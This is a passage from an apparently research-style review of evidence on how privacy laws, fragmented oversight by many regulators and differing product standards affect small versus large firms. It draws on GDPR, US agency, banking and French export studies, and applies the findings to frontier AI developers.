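The fall in new apps probably did more harm. After the GDPR, 47% fewer apps entered each quarter. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as entry overall. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, or they would have abandoned only the apps that nobody was going to use. In the researchers' model of the market, consumers eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

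Janßen and colleagues had no proper comparison group either. In the year after the deadline, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of those from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the law affected developers worldwide or something else caused the exits. Three findings suggest that it was the law. Exits spiked exactly when it took effect, they were about twice as common among apps that asked for sensitive data, and one in seven German developers in a survey reported withdrawing an app because of new requirements and costs. The evidence on entry is weaker, because new apps were already becoming rarer before May 2018. The researchers think developers were anticipating the law, but a general slowdown in app-making would produce much the same pattern.

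Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that after May 2018 European technology ventures received fewer and smaller investments relative to ventures in the United States and the rest of the world. A trade-press account, AdExchanger's *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR*, reports a relative drop of 36%. The decline was sharpest for newer ventures and for those that depended on data or sold to consumers. A boom in American startups could also widen the funding gap, but it would not obviously widen it most for data businesses.

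*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) deals with that problem more directly. It compares changes in funding between data-heavy and other industries, then compares that difference between Europe and the United States. Investment rounds with American investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone. The data stop in 2019, so they cannot show whether investment later recovered.

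*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) has the clearest comparison group of the studies and found the smallest overall burden. It used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare about 37,000 firms that used data centres in either Europe or the United States, but not both. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than similar American ones and used 15% less computing.

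From these changes they estimated that the law had raised the cost of using data by 22% on average. Total production costs rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software, because firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and still more on everything else. The estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, such as answering customers' deletion requests. It leaves out fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer, which matter most in the entry model.

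Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms, though they call this evidence suggestive. The entry model gives large firms an advantage only in fixed costs, but if this pattern is general, they have one in variable costs too. Total costs rose by less than 1%, so the advantage in variable costs is probably too small to drive many firms out of business on its own.

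The results on apps and startups support the claim that regulation reduces entry by small firms. But none of these studies covers products that cost nearly as much to develop as a frontier model, and they cannot show whether any of the missing firms would have grown to rival the leaders.

### One text, many enforcers

The GDPR reduced the differences between national laws by replacing a 1995 directive that each EU country had written into law in its own way. Maximum fines under those laws typically ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. Concentration rose after the change, at least for a while. If differing rules were the main reason that large firms gain ground, moving to one text should have helped small firms instead.

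That doesn't prove harmonization fails to help small firms, because the GDPR was also much stricter. Like the $30 million common rule in the three-market example, it may have helped firms that sell in many countries and hurt the smallest ones. The studies measure only the net result. For example, a firm that trades in Germany and France counts as one European firm in Demirer and colleagues' data, so the 22% already includes any saving on data costs from having one law instead of two. The safest reading is that a strict law can shift business towards large firms even when it makes countries' rules more alike.

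Each country still enforced the GDPR through its own data protection authority, which allows a comparison between regulators. In cross-border cases, the authority where a company has its main establishment takes the lead, though others keep considerable power. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 authorities said they lacked enough staff, money or technology. Websites under the same law could therefore face closer supervision in one country than in another.

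Johnson and colleagues measured regulatory strictness with a 2008 EU survey in which companies rated how strict their national regulator was compared with others. Germany and Sweden had the strictest ratings, and Bulgaria and Greece had the most lenient. The differences between sites under strict and lenient regulators were modest. After the researchers accounted for each site's popularity, number of ads and other characteristics, strictness had no statistically significant relationship with the size of the initial cut in vendors or the speed of recovery.

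They did find that sites used fewer vendors when more people were searching Google for information about the GDPR, and that this relationship was weaker where regulators were strict. They suggest that sites expected lenient regulators to act mainly when the public was paying attention. However, the ratings were ten years old by 2018, and the comparison covers how many vendors sites used, not which vendors gained share.

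Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure the effect of strictness, because it compares a site under a strict regulator with one under a lenient regulator. None of the GDPR studies described here tests the effect of divergence, which would require comparing firms that answer to several different regulators with firms that answer to one, at the same overall level of strictness.

*GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) found that investment fell more after the GDPR when a venture and its lead investor were not in the same state or union. Distant investors may find it harder to judge whether a startup complies, much as websites struggle to judge whether their vendors do.

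Sites with a small proportion of EU visitors also cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the law bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue. A company that earns all its revenue in the EU risks a fine of up to 4% of that revenue, while one that earns only 5% of its revenue there risks a fine of up to 80% of its EU revenue. A company with a small business in each of several countries would face that risk in every country that set fines this way, and might reasonably decide that some of those markets were not worth the risk.

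The €20 million alternative makes the maximum fine even heavier for small companies. It exceeds 4% of revenue for any company with revenue below €500 million, and it is twice the annual revenue of a company that takes in €10 million. In practice, regulators rarely fine small firms that much. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 public GDPR fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000. But a website deciding in May 2018 whether to keep a little-known vendor could not have known that.

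## Financial regulation and firms answering to several regulators

American financial companies often answer to several federal regulators on the same subject. A bank may have to satisfy the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and, if it trades derivatives, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Other industries have fewer overlaps. Researchers can therefore compare firms that have many regulators with firms that have few, under roughly the same amount of regulation, which the GDPR studies could not do. Kalmenovitz and colleagues made this comparison for listed US companies in all industries in their 2025 Journal of Finance study of overlapping agencies.

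Having several regulators might raise a firm's costs if they duplicate or contradict each other. But it might also help the firm by letting it lobby the most sympathetic agency or follow the least restrictive rules.

### How the study counts regulators

The Federal Register is the US government's daily record of proposed rules, final rules and notices, which include hearings and enforcement actions. Kalmenovitz and colleagues took its text from 1994 to 2019 and used software that groups words that tend to appear together. This gave them 100 topics, such as endangered species and health insurance. For each topic and year, they worked out what share of the words each agency had written and calculated

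fragmentation of a topic = 1 − (sum of the agencies' squared shares)

This measure is one minus the HHI, with shares as fractions instead of percentages. If the Federal Reserve writes 95% of the words on a topic and the Securities and Exchange Commission writes 5%, the topic's fragmentation is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025), or 0.095. Four agencies with equal shares give 0.75. The least fragmented topic, securities rules for investment companies, scores about 0.34, and freedom of information scores 0.95.

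The researchers then used each company's annual report to see which topics mattered to it. Suppose 60% of a bank's report concerns the topic that scores 0.095 and 40% concerns one that scores 0.75. The bank's score is 0.6 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.357. The researchers calculated scores for 60,573 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). Real scores lie close together, averaging 0.77 in the lowest fifth and 0.85 in the highest, with a standard deviation of 0.027. A firm's score rises by about one standard deviation if half its report concerns a topic that was split equally among four agencies and is now split equally among five.

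The score reflects a company's topics, which may not match its actual dealings with regulators. Four of the five highest-scoring companies are banks, and the fifth is Oneida, a tableware maker. As a check, the researchers counted the agencies that named each company in the Federal Register, and higher-scoring companies were named by a wider spread of agencies. The scores matched the agencies named in companies' own annual reports significantly only in finance, so the score is probably most reliable there.

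### Many regulators or much regulation

A topic that many agencies regulate may simply have many rules. To separate the effect of having many agencies from the effect of having many rules, the researchers also measured how many words the Federal Register devoted to each company's topics. They held this word count constant, along with the company's size and the range of its topics. They compared each company with itself over time and, in the strictest version, with others in the same industry and year.

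The quantity of regulation had no significant relationship with overhead costs or productivity, whereas fragmentation did. Both went with slower growth.

Word counts are a poor measure of strictness, however, because a ban can be shorter than a reporting form. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, points out that many pages of the Federal Register contain no regulation, and that the government also publishes repeals there. The fragmentation study therefore separates fragmentation from the volume of rules better than from their strictness. If subjects that attract more agencies also attract stricter requirements, part of the estimated effect of fragmentation is due to strictness.

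### Costs, growth and competitors

The table shows the changes in the following year that were associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation, according to the study's December 2022 draft.

| Outcome | Change | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead costs, as a share of assets | +1.0 percentage point | 27% |
| Sales growth | −4.2 percentage points | 11% |
| Asset growth | −5.7 percentage points | 12% |
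| Listed companies with similar products | −6.1 companies | 26 (median) |

Overhead rose slightly, by 3.8% of a standard deviation, and return on assets fell by about one percentage point. Productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation, though this result was only weakly significant in the strictest comparison. The effects on growth look much larger, since 4.2 points is more than a third of the average company's sales growth.

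The draft's estimates are probably too large to take at face value. Sales grew by 9.5% a year in the most fragmented fifth of companies and by 12.9% in the least fragmented fifth, a gap of 3.4 points, though the two groups were about three standard deviations apart in fragmentation. When the researchers left out companies whose assets had changed by more than 20% in a year, the estimated effect on sales growth fell by over 40%. Fragmentation also fell from about 0.85 to 0.75 over the period, according to *Regulators and Gatekeepers* (2023), a summary from LeBow College of Business, which is part of one researcher's university. At the draft's estimated rate, that decline alone would have added about 15 points to annual sales growth, which is hard to believe.

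The direction of the effects is better supported than their size. In the published version, Kalmenovitz and colleagues matched companies with topics at random 1,000 times to check that their results were not due to chance. They also looked for a sudden change in one topic's fragmentation that, like the start of the GDPR, hit some companies much harder than others, but found none large enough to use. Something else may therefore have changed both a company's regulators and its growth.

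Fewer companies also entered fragmented industries. A one standard deviation increase in fragmentation was associated with 0.67 fewer stock market flotations among companies with similar products and 8.6% more companies leaving the industry. The published version adds that small firms in particular became more likely to leave. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found little correlation between fragmentation and firm size, so small firms do not seem to have more regulators than large ones. More likely, a similar burden weighs more on a small firm, as the entry model predicts.

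The study, however, counts a company as entering a market only when it lists on the stock market or moves in from another industry. The draft's main measure counts a company as leaving when its products no longer resemble its competitors', even if it is still in business. A startup that closes before listing never appears in the data. The results therefore support the claim that fragmented oversight drives small firms out of markets, but only for small firms that are publicly listed.

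Singla notes that US industries have become more concentrated over the last three or four decades. Federal oversight became less fragmented during much of that time, so fragmentation cannot explain the national trend, although it may still affect which firms survive in a particular industry.

### Inconsistent and duplicate rules

Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of two agencies that ask a factory for pollution figures. The agencies duplicate each other if they ask for the same figures, and they are inconsistent if one requires metric units and the other imperial. In harder cases, a company may not know which agency to satisfy and cannot plan around decisions that neither has made yet.

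The researchers used authorship as a proxy for conflicts between rules, rather than reading the rules to find them. Nearly 80% of Federal Register documents have one agency as author, and the rest have several. Agencies that write a rule together are unlikely to contradict each other in it. If inconsistency is costly, fragmentation should therefore harm companies less when agencies regulate their topics mostly through joint documents.

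It did less harm to these companies on most measures. In the draft, its effect on overhead was about a fifth smaller, its effect on asset growth about a third smaller, and its effect on return on assets nearly half as large. The effects on sales growth and productivity did not differ significantly.

The draft's figures only partly support the study's conclusion that inconsistency does more harm than duplication. Four fifths of the effect on overhead remained even where agencies mostly wrote rules together. Remaining inconsistency may explain some of this, since a topic counted as jointly written if most of its documents were, and single agencies could have written the rest. Joint writing may also remove duplication, because two agencies that agree on one rule may need only one form. The test is therefore better evidence that coordination between regulators lowers costs than that inconsistency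 matters more than duplication.

Few of these inconsistencies are likely to be strict contradictions, where obeying one rule means breaking another. A factory, for example, can report in both metric and imperial units. Most of the study's evidence probably concerns additional requirements rather than rules that would force a developer to build two products.

### Lobbying and takeovers

Companies under more fragmented oversight spent less on lobbying. The draft's estimates imply that they spent roughly $160,000 to $180,000 less a year for each standard-deviation increase in fragmentation. The researchers suggest that lobbying is less worthwhile when a company does not know which agency to lobby and when each agency controls only part of the outcome.

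Fragmented oversight could limit the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described, in which a dominant firm seeks rules that hurt its rivals, because it is easier to get such a rule from one regulator than from five. Fragmentation might thus raise small firms' costs while also protecting them from rules that large firms had shaped. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Regulators may have career reasons to create overlaps, so some fragmentation may benefit them more than the public. Using records of federal employees, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that staff were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into subjects outside its core expertise.

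Regulation can also concentrate an industry through takeovers. Fich, Griffin and Kalmenovitz (2023) found in *Regulatory Burden and M&A Activity* that as federal regulation increased, large firms bought more companies and small firms became more likely to sell themselves. The buyers were often in related businesses and already dealt with much the same regulation.

However, fragmentation seems to discourage takeovers. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, buyers avoid companies with fragmented oversight, especially when they would pay in cash or buy across state lines. These companies are less attractive because they have higher compliance costs and grow cautiously. A small firm without a buyer stays independent, at least for a while. But investors in startups often expect to profit from selling them, so a law that deters buyers might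 also discourage people from funding new firms.

### Federal agencies and foreign governments

All the agencies in the main study belong to the US federal government. The president and Congress can order them to coordinate, and a company can challenge any of them in the same courts. Separate countries answer to no common authority, so their rules could conflict more often and for longer. The American estimates may therefore understate the cost of international divergence.

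A company also can't avoid a federal agency by withdrawing from part of the United States. It either meets every federal requirement for its business or leaves that business. An international company can skip one country and continue elsewhere, so differing national rules should threaten its survival less. The federal evidence is therefore weaker support for the claim that firms withdraw from particular markets than for the claim that several regulators cost firms more than one.

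### A survey of international financial firms

Evidence on differing national rules comes mainly from the financial industry. In July and August 2017, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, surveyed 251 compliance officers, risk managers and senior executives in 16 countries. IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) reported that differences between countries' rules cost financial institutions 5% to 10% of their annual revenue.

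The same respondents spent the money on extra staff, training, consultants and separate computer systems, according to IFAC's *Falta de armonización normativa* (2018), the Spanish edition of the full report. 71% called divergence a moderate or substantial barrier to expanding into new regions, and 51% said it had taken resources away from managing risk. Differing rules may therefore weaken safeguards inside a firm even if they don't drive it out of the market.

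The most common complaint was about supervision, with about three quarters of respondents reporting significant or very significant inconsistencies in how supervisors in different countries interpreted or applied rules. Shared rules would not remove that problem, as experience with the GDPR, a single law with many enforcers, also suggests.

Smaller institutions reported heavier costs. The press release says those with annual revenue below $100 million were twice as likely as larger ones to call the costs "very material". The full report's figures show a smaller gap. About a fifth of respondents chose that answer in each of the three groups below $100 million, compared with 11% to 14% in the two groups above. The five groups averaged only 50 respondents, so chance could account for much of the difference.

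The 5% to 10% figure deserves more suspicion. It rests on estimates by executives, who had an interest in presenting regulation as expensive. It also looks high next to the cost of complying with all government rules, which *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) puts at no more than 3.3% of the average American firm's wage bill. Financial firms with foreign operations surely spend more than the average firm, but the survey's figure covers only the cost of differences between countries' rules, and it is a percentage of revenue, which is normally much larger than the wage bill.

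GFMA's *The Costs of Fragmentation and Possible Solutions* (2025), a report from a financial markets trade association, still cited the $780 billion global total that IFAC inferred from the 2017 survey answers. The survey is reasonable evidence that compliance staff regard divergence as a serious cost and that many smaller firms agree, but weak evidence of how much divergence costs.

### Small banks

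Small American banks are a common example of firms that regulation has driven out of business. Critics often blame the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The best recent data come from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which asks hundreds of community bankers each year how much of their spending goes on compliance. Siems (2025), who works for CSBS, matched the 2015–2024 answers with the banks' financial statements and divided the banks into four groups by size.

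The smallest banks spent about 11% to 15.5% of their payroll on compliance, compared with 6% to 10% at the largest, according to a summary in ABA Banking Journal (2025). The gap was widest for consulting costs. ICBA's *CSBS* (2025), a note from a lobby group for small banks, reports that compliance accounted for 50% to 64% of these costs at the smallest banks and 19% to 30% at the largest. The largest banks in the survey are still community banks, so it does not show how small banks compare with banks the size of JPMorgan Chase.

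This pattern is consistent with compliance having a fixed cost, since a small bank needs some of the same reports and expertise as a bigger one. Hiring consultants evidently does not remove small banks' disadvantage, even though thousands of banks face similar rules.

The data begin five years after Dodd-Frank passed, so they cannot show its effect. The number of commercial banks in the United States had also been falling for decades, from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,500 in 2010. Many disappeared in mergers after the states and Congress lifted restrictions on banking across state lines. These separate state rules had protected small banks by keeping large ones out of many local markets, and lifting those rules helped large banks grow. A fair test of Dodd-Frank would need to establish that small banks disappeared faster after 2010 than the earlier decline would predict, after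 accounting for the financial crisis and the low interest rates that followed.

Large banks also paid heavily for compliance in those years. Trebbi and colleagues quote a 2014 letter in which Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders that the bank would have added 13,000 employees in three years for regulation, compliance and internal controls. A bank that large can absorb the cost, but the figure shows that regulators did not impose the same requirements on every bank.

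Bankers' complaints also vary with politics and the economy. CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025) reports that regulation fell to sixth among bankers' external concerns in the 2025 survey, while the margin between what banks earn on loans and pay on deposits ranked first. The Kansas City Fed notes that bankers worry about technology costs as well as compliance. Both kinds of spending may favour larger banks, so a small bank may have several reasons for selling itself to a bigger one.

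### Which firms pay most

Economists disagree about whether the smallest firms bear the heaviest regulatory burden across the economy. Singla argues that they do. He used machine learning to extract compliance costs from US agencies' cost estimates for major rules. His data cover what he calls social regulation, mostly environmental and workplace safety rules, from 1970 to 2018. They exclude financial regulation because agencies do not report comparable costs for it.

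On these figures, regulation cost the average small firm $9,093 per employee and the average large firm $5,246. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large ones, compared with firms in the same state, industry and year. The gap was widest, at 7.7%, between firms with fewer than five employees and firms with at least 1,000. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that another trend in the regulated industries caused the change.

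Singla estimates that rising regulatory costs explain 31% to 37% of the growth in American firms' market power. He also found, in companies' comments on proposed rules, that large firms opposed regulation in general but supported rules that hurt small firms. This is direct evidence for the theory that firms try to raise their rivals' costs, at least in the industries he studied.

Trebbi and colleagues found a different pattern, in which the share of a firm's wages spent on compliance work rose with size up to about 500 employees and then declined. The share at firms of around that size was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. They calculated these shares by rating 19,636 job tasks on how closely each related to regulation, then combining the ratings with government data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

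They attribute the rise to laws that exempt small firms and the decline to economies of scale, since large firms can give compliance work to specialists. They found no sign that differences in how inspectors treat firms of different sizes mattered much. The peak remained when they added equipment costs or compared only firms in the same industry. In a 2024 Fortune article, they estimated that compliance wages alone totaled $239 billion in 2014, about two thirds of what American businesses paid in income tax that year.

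Singla uses agencies' predictions of costs, while Trebbi and colleagues estimated what firms actually paid their staff. If a small firm finds a cheaper way to comply, or doesn't comply at all, its compliance costs would appear high in Singla's data and low in Trebbi and colleagues' data. Trebbi and colleagues' measure also covers many more kinds of regulation, including state and local rules.

Trebbi and colleagues may still understate the burden on the smallest firms. They left out payments to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. Industry surveys suggest that these payments are a small part of total compliance costs, but the community bank data suggest that they matter more to small firms. The researchers also did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up compliance systems, and they studied only existing firms, so a company that gave up because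 of that cost would not appear in their figures.

Neither study isolates the effect of differing rules. A firm trying to catch up with the frontier developers would probably employ several hundred people at some point, and Trebbi and colleagues found the heaviest burden at about that size. But the difference is modest. They estimate that a firm of 500 employees spends roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more of its wage bill on compliance than the smallest firms do, and the gap with the largest firms is smaller.

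## Product standards and which firms keep exporting

Exporters offer a more direct test of differing rules than banks or listed companies do, because researchers can use customs records to follow the same product into countries with different rules and see which firms keep selling there. A French cheesemaker that already meets French rules, for example, faces another rule at each foreign border. These rules are set by the importing country, unlike licences for sensitive technology, which a government requires of its own exporters.

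### Food and plant-health rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can object to one another's product rules in its committees. Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (*Product standards and margins of trade*, 2015) used the EU's objections to foreign rules on food safety, animal health and plant health to identify rules that exporters found restrictive. They then traced exports of the affected products in French customs records. The 2013 version of the paper covers 80 objections and the years 1995 to 2005.

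A disputed rule lowered the chance that a French firm exported the affected product to the country that imposed it by 2.2 percentage points, and raised an existing exporter's chance of leaving that market by about 2 points. These changes are small, since the firms in the data were exporting in roughly 70% of cases. Sales fell more, by about 22% for a firm of median size that kept exporting. The estimates imply that this loss shrinks as a firm's total exports grow, and disappears for a firm that exports about ten times as much as the median. Large firms were also less likely to leave.

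The 22% figure fell to about 9% when the researchers did not account for how much each market mattered to French exporters. Their results on prices are even less reliable. Exporters' prices rose by about 8% in the fullest comparison and by several times as much in others, but fell in one check.

Firms with larger total exports across all markets were better protected. Having a large share of French sales in the affected country made no clear difference. Fontagné and colleagues suggest that large exporters could use resources from unaffected markets to pay for compliance, then win customers from the firms that had left.

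These results cover unusually burdensome rules, because governments object mainly when a rule hurts their exporters and the market is large. Macedoni and Weinberger counted all health and technical rules, disputed or not, and found that doubling their prevalence was associated with only 1.9% fewer exporters. On the other hand, the French study excluded firms that had exported a product to a country in fewer than four years, and these occasional exporters may be the easiest to drive away.

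The study also mixes strict rules with rules that are just different. In 2005, for example, the EU complained that the United States accepted only fruit and vegetables grown with American-made pesticides, some of which the EU did not permit, so a grower would have been unable to obey both. The United States replied that pesticides could come from anywhere as long as its environmental agency had registered them, so the rules may have conflicted less than they seemed to. Another American rule, on refrigerating and labelling eggs, exempted producers with 3,000 hens or fewer, so it applied only to larger producers, which are the ones likely to export.

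Governments settled or partly settled about 45% of the objections raised between 1996 and 2005, mostly by informal agreement. Settlement took about three years on average. This delay matters more for AI than for a product like eggs, because developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

### Large exporters that leave

Technical rules cover matters such as labelling, product design and testing. Fontagné and Orefice (2018), in *Let's try next door*, studied technical rules that the EU had objected to and found that firms serving many countries were especially likely to leave a market that imposed one. This fits poorly with the idea that large firms stay while small ones leave, since firms that serve many countries are usually large.

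According to the 2016 working paper, which covers 1997 to 2007, a disputed technical rule cut the chance that a French firm exported the product to the country imposing it by 4.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 4.6 points larger for firms that had sold the product in more than 17 markets with no disputed rule in 1995. The rule also raised the chance that a firm stopped exporting the product to that country by 2.5 points on average, and by a further 1.1 points for these firms, though the 1.1 is only weakly significant. In 2005, these firms made up about 1% of exporters, counting each firm once per product, and a third of French exports. They start with a higher chance of exporting to any given country, so part of their larger drop may reflect that higher starting point.

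The explanation is that these firms have somewhere else to go. In the entry model, a firm sells in market j when its profit there, s × V_j, at least covers the cost of the rule, F_j. A firm with limited staff or output also has to consider what the same resources could earn in another country. If that amount is R, the firm stays only when

s × V_j − F_j ≥ R

Suppose complying with a rule costs each firm $10 million. A large firm that earns $30 million in the market could afford to comply and would keep $20 million, but it leaves if it can earn $25 million by selling the goods elsewhere. A small firm that earns $12 million and has no other market stays for the remaining $2 million.

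Fontagné and Orefice found direct evidence of this switching. Firms that faced a disputed rule in one country entered more new countries the following year, particularly if they already served many. An AI developer has less need to choose between countries, because an extra copy of a model costs little. But its engineers and computing capacity are limited, so it may still prefer to use them for an easier market.

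The two French studies differ on how firm size affects exporting. In the study of technical rules, larger firms were slightly less likely to keep exporting to a country with a disputed rule, even after the researchers accounted for how many countries each firm served. Firms with a large share of French sales in that country were more likely to stay. In the food study, a disputed rule deterred large firms less than small ones, and a firm's share of French sales made no clear difference. The researchers use the fact that large firms serve many markets to explain both why they leave in the first study and why they stay in the second. Knowing that a firm serves many markets therefore does little by itself to predict whether it will stay. How much the firm would lose by leaving, compared with what it could earn elsewhere, is probably a better guide.

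Some large firms gain from technical rules. Among firms that kept exporting and complied with a rule, those serving many countries increased their sales by about 16% relative to the others, though this gain was not statistically significant under a stricter definition of serving many countries. Average export prices rose by about 13%.

Total French exports of a product were about 50% lower in markets where a technical rule was in dispute. Firms that entered or left the market during the period accounted for about two thirds of the effect, which led Fontagné and Orefice to conclude that the rules act mainly as a fixed cost. But the results for individual firms suggest a much smaller drop. Firms in the data were exporting in about half of all cases, so a fall of 4.6 percentage points in that share means roughly a tenth fewer exporters, and their average sales did not fall. The 50% gap probably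 also reflects differences between markets that existed before the disputes.

Large firms still fare better than small ones overall, because a firm that sells in twenty countries can leave one and keep nineteen, while a firm with a single foreign market loses all its exports if it leaves. But the country that imposed the rule may lose some of its best suppliers, and Fontagné and Orefice conclude that the average productivity of the firms selling there falls. An unusual national rule can therefore strengthen large firms worldwide without strengthening them in the country that adopted it.

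Neither study shows who took over the lost customers, because French customs records do not cover local producers or exporters from other countries. The local market may have become more concentrated, or local producers may have gained those customers.

### When countries adopt the same standard

If differing rules keep small firms from exporting, a common rule should allow some of them to start. Reyes tested this on European standards for electrical goods. EU law sets broad safety requirements, and a European standards body writes detailed standards for meeting them. A manufacturer may prove its product's safety another way, but anecdotal evidence suggests that this costs too much to be practical. In 1997 an industry association reported that American manufacturers paid an average of $92,000 to certify a single type of machine for the EU.

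Under agreements signed in 1991 and 1996, the European body began to replace its own standards with international ones. The share of its standards that were purely European fell from about 50% in the early 1990s to 25% in 2008. The change came faster in some industries than in others, so Reyes could compare them. The table shows how American electronics firms differed in 1992 by where they sold.

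| American electronics firms in 1992 | Number of firms | Average sales ($ million) | Average employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported to the EU | 2,722 | 64.1 | 384 |
| Exported only to other places | 1,248 | 14.4 | 110 |
| Did not export | 4,015 | 4.0 | 45 |

In industries where European standards moved closer to international ones, more American firms began exporting to the EU. These new exporters were smaller and less productive than the firms already selling there, whose sales fell as competition increased. Tariff cuts had no measurable effect on entry, as one would expect if a fixed cost was keeping firms out.

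Mid-sized firms got most of the benefit. The effect was stronger among firms that already exported to developing countries than among firms that did not export. Those countries mostly used international standards, if they used any. A firm with 110 employees that already sold abroad was close enough to the entry cutoff for a cheaper standard to matter. A common AI rule might likewise help companies that already have customers in several countries more than it helps new startups.

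This is the best evidence so far that making rules more alike can spread a market among more firms. Its one serious gap is that Reyes counted how many European standards matched international ones but could not measure how demanding they were. Some firms may have entered because the new standards were easier to meet, whether or not other countries used them.

Mutual recognition may work better than harmonization. One study that Fontagné and Orefice review found that agreements between countries to accept each other's tests increased trade strongly, while agreements on a common standard did not. Another found that harmonization within a region increased trade between its members but reduced exports from countries outside it. Mutual recognition can also resolve disputes. In 1995 Canada, Peru and Chile complained that a French labelling rule stopped them from selling their scallops as *coquilles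 Saint-Jacques*, and the governments settled this way within a year.

### Common standards that firms may ignore

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, reached a different result from Reyes. They studied voluntary standards written by industry experts, such as those for screw threads, wifi and quality management. Their database holds about 1.1 million standard documents from 1995 to 2014. Standards bodies in more than one country had adopted nearly half of these documents.

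When two countries adopted the same standard, trade between them in the affected products rose by 0.59%. Because such adoptions were so common, the researchers credit them with up to 13% of the growth in world trade over the period.

| French exporters, by total exports | Change in sales after a standard became common |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +0.5% (not significant) |
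| Third quarter | +0.5% (not significant) |
| Largest quarter | +1.1% |

Common standards had no significant effect on whether firms exported to a country at all. The large firms that gained sold more goods at slightly higher prices.

The gap between large and mid-sized firms is less certain than the table suggests, because the estimates for the middle two quarters are positive but imprecise, and the difference between 0.5% and 1.1% could be due to chance. The contrast with the smallest quarter is more certain. When the researchers divided firms into ten groups instead of four, only the top three gained.

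A firm that does not meet a mandatory standard cannot sell, so lowering the cost of meeting it lets in firms that were just below the cutoff, and they take sales from firms already there. A firm that ignores a voluntary standard can still sell, though perhaps to fewer customers. A common voluntary standard therefore lets in no new firms, but it makes adoption more profitable for firms that can afford it.

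Suppose adopting a voluntary standard costs $10 million and raises a firm's profit by 5% in every country that uses it. A firm that earns $100 million in each country gains $5 million a year per country, so adoption pays for itself within a year if two countries use the standard. A firm that earns $20 million in each country gains only $1 million, so it would need ten countries to recover the cost in a year. The French data fit this reasoning. As more countries adopted a standard, the gains grew and spread to firms in the third quartile by size, though the largest firms still gained most.

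Schmidt and Steingress could not see which firms had adopted a standard. They take the lack of new exporters as a sign that most of the standards in their data were voluntary. That is reasonable, but the same result cannot then serve as independent proof that voluntary standards fail to bring in new firms.

The legal distinction is also blurred. The European electrical standards that Reyes studied are voluntary on paper, and Schmidt and Steingress include European standards in their own data. The cost of ignoring a standard probably matters more than its legal status. Other differences between the two studies could also explain some of the conflict. One followed American firms entering the EU in a single industry over five-year intervals, while the other followed French firms in all industries year by year.

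A voluntary standard can become mandatory later. For instance, the US government wrote an international standard for fire-resistant cables into its regulations. Schmidt and Steingress warn that large firms have strong reasons to lobby for such changes, which would raise their smaller rivals' costs. A voluntary AI safety standard could also become mandatory if regulators or big customers began to insist on it. Small developers could ignore it at first but would later face an entry cost.

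### When a shift to larger firms helps buyers

Buyers can be better off with fewer, larger suppliers. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, firms differ in product quality, and those with better products sell more. A rule imposes the same fixed cost on every firm, so the firms with the lowest quality leave the market. Their earlier work on Chilean manufacturers supports the model, since larger firms tended to use better inputs and the smallest were the most likely to close when rules became stricter.

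Whether people gain from a product standard depends on how firms set prices. If every firm adds the same percentage to its costs, the market already divides production efficiently. Driving out small firms then reduces choice, and the standard is worthwhile only if it prevents a harm that buyers overlook, such as pesticide residues. If better firms add a larger markup, they sell too little and weaker firms sell too much. A standard that shifts production towards the better firms can then raise welfare even if it has no safety benefit.

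Suppose two products each cost $5 to make. A buyer values the good one at $12 and the poor one at $7, and they sell for $11 and $5.50. She buys the poor one because it leaves her $1.50 better off, compared with $1 for the good one. But the good product would have created $7 of value ($12 minus $5), while the poor one creates only $2. If a rule drives out the poor product and she buys the good one, society gains $5, less the cost of complying.

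But she herself loses 50 cents, and the producer's profit rises from $0.50 to $6. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, higher profits attract new high-quality firms, and buyers benefit from the extra competition. Where few new firms can afford to enter, as in frontier AI, the surviving firms might keep the profit. The model also assumes everyone can judge quality perfectly, which is unrealistic for AI systems because their flaws may surprise even their developers.

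The argument also depends on the weakest firms being the ones that leave. In the French study of technical rules, firms serving many countries, which were among the most productive, were more likely than others to leave. A country whose rule drives away such firms gets less competition without the improvement in quality.

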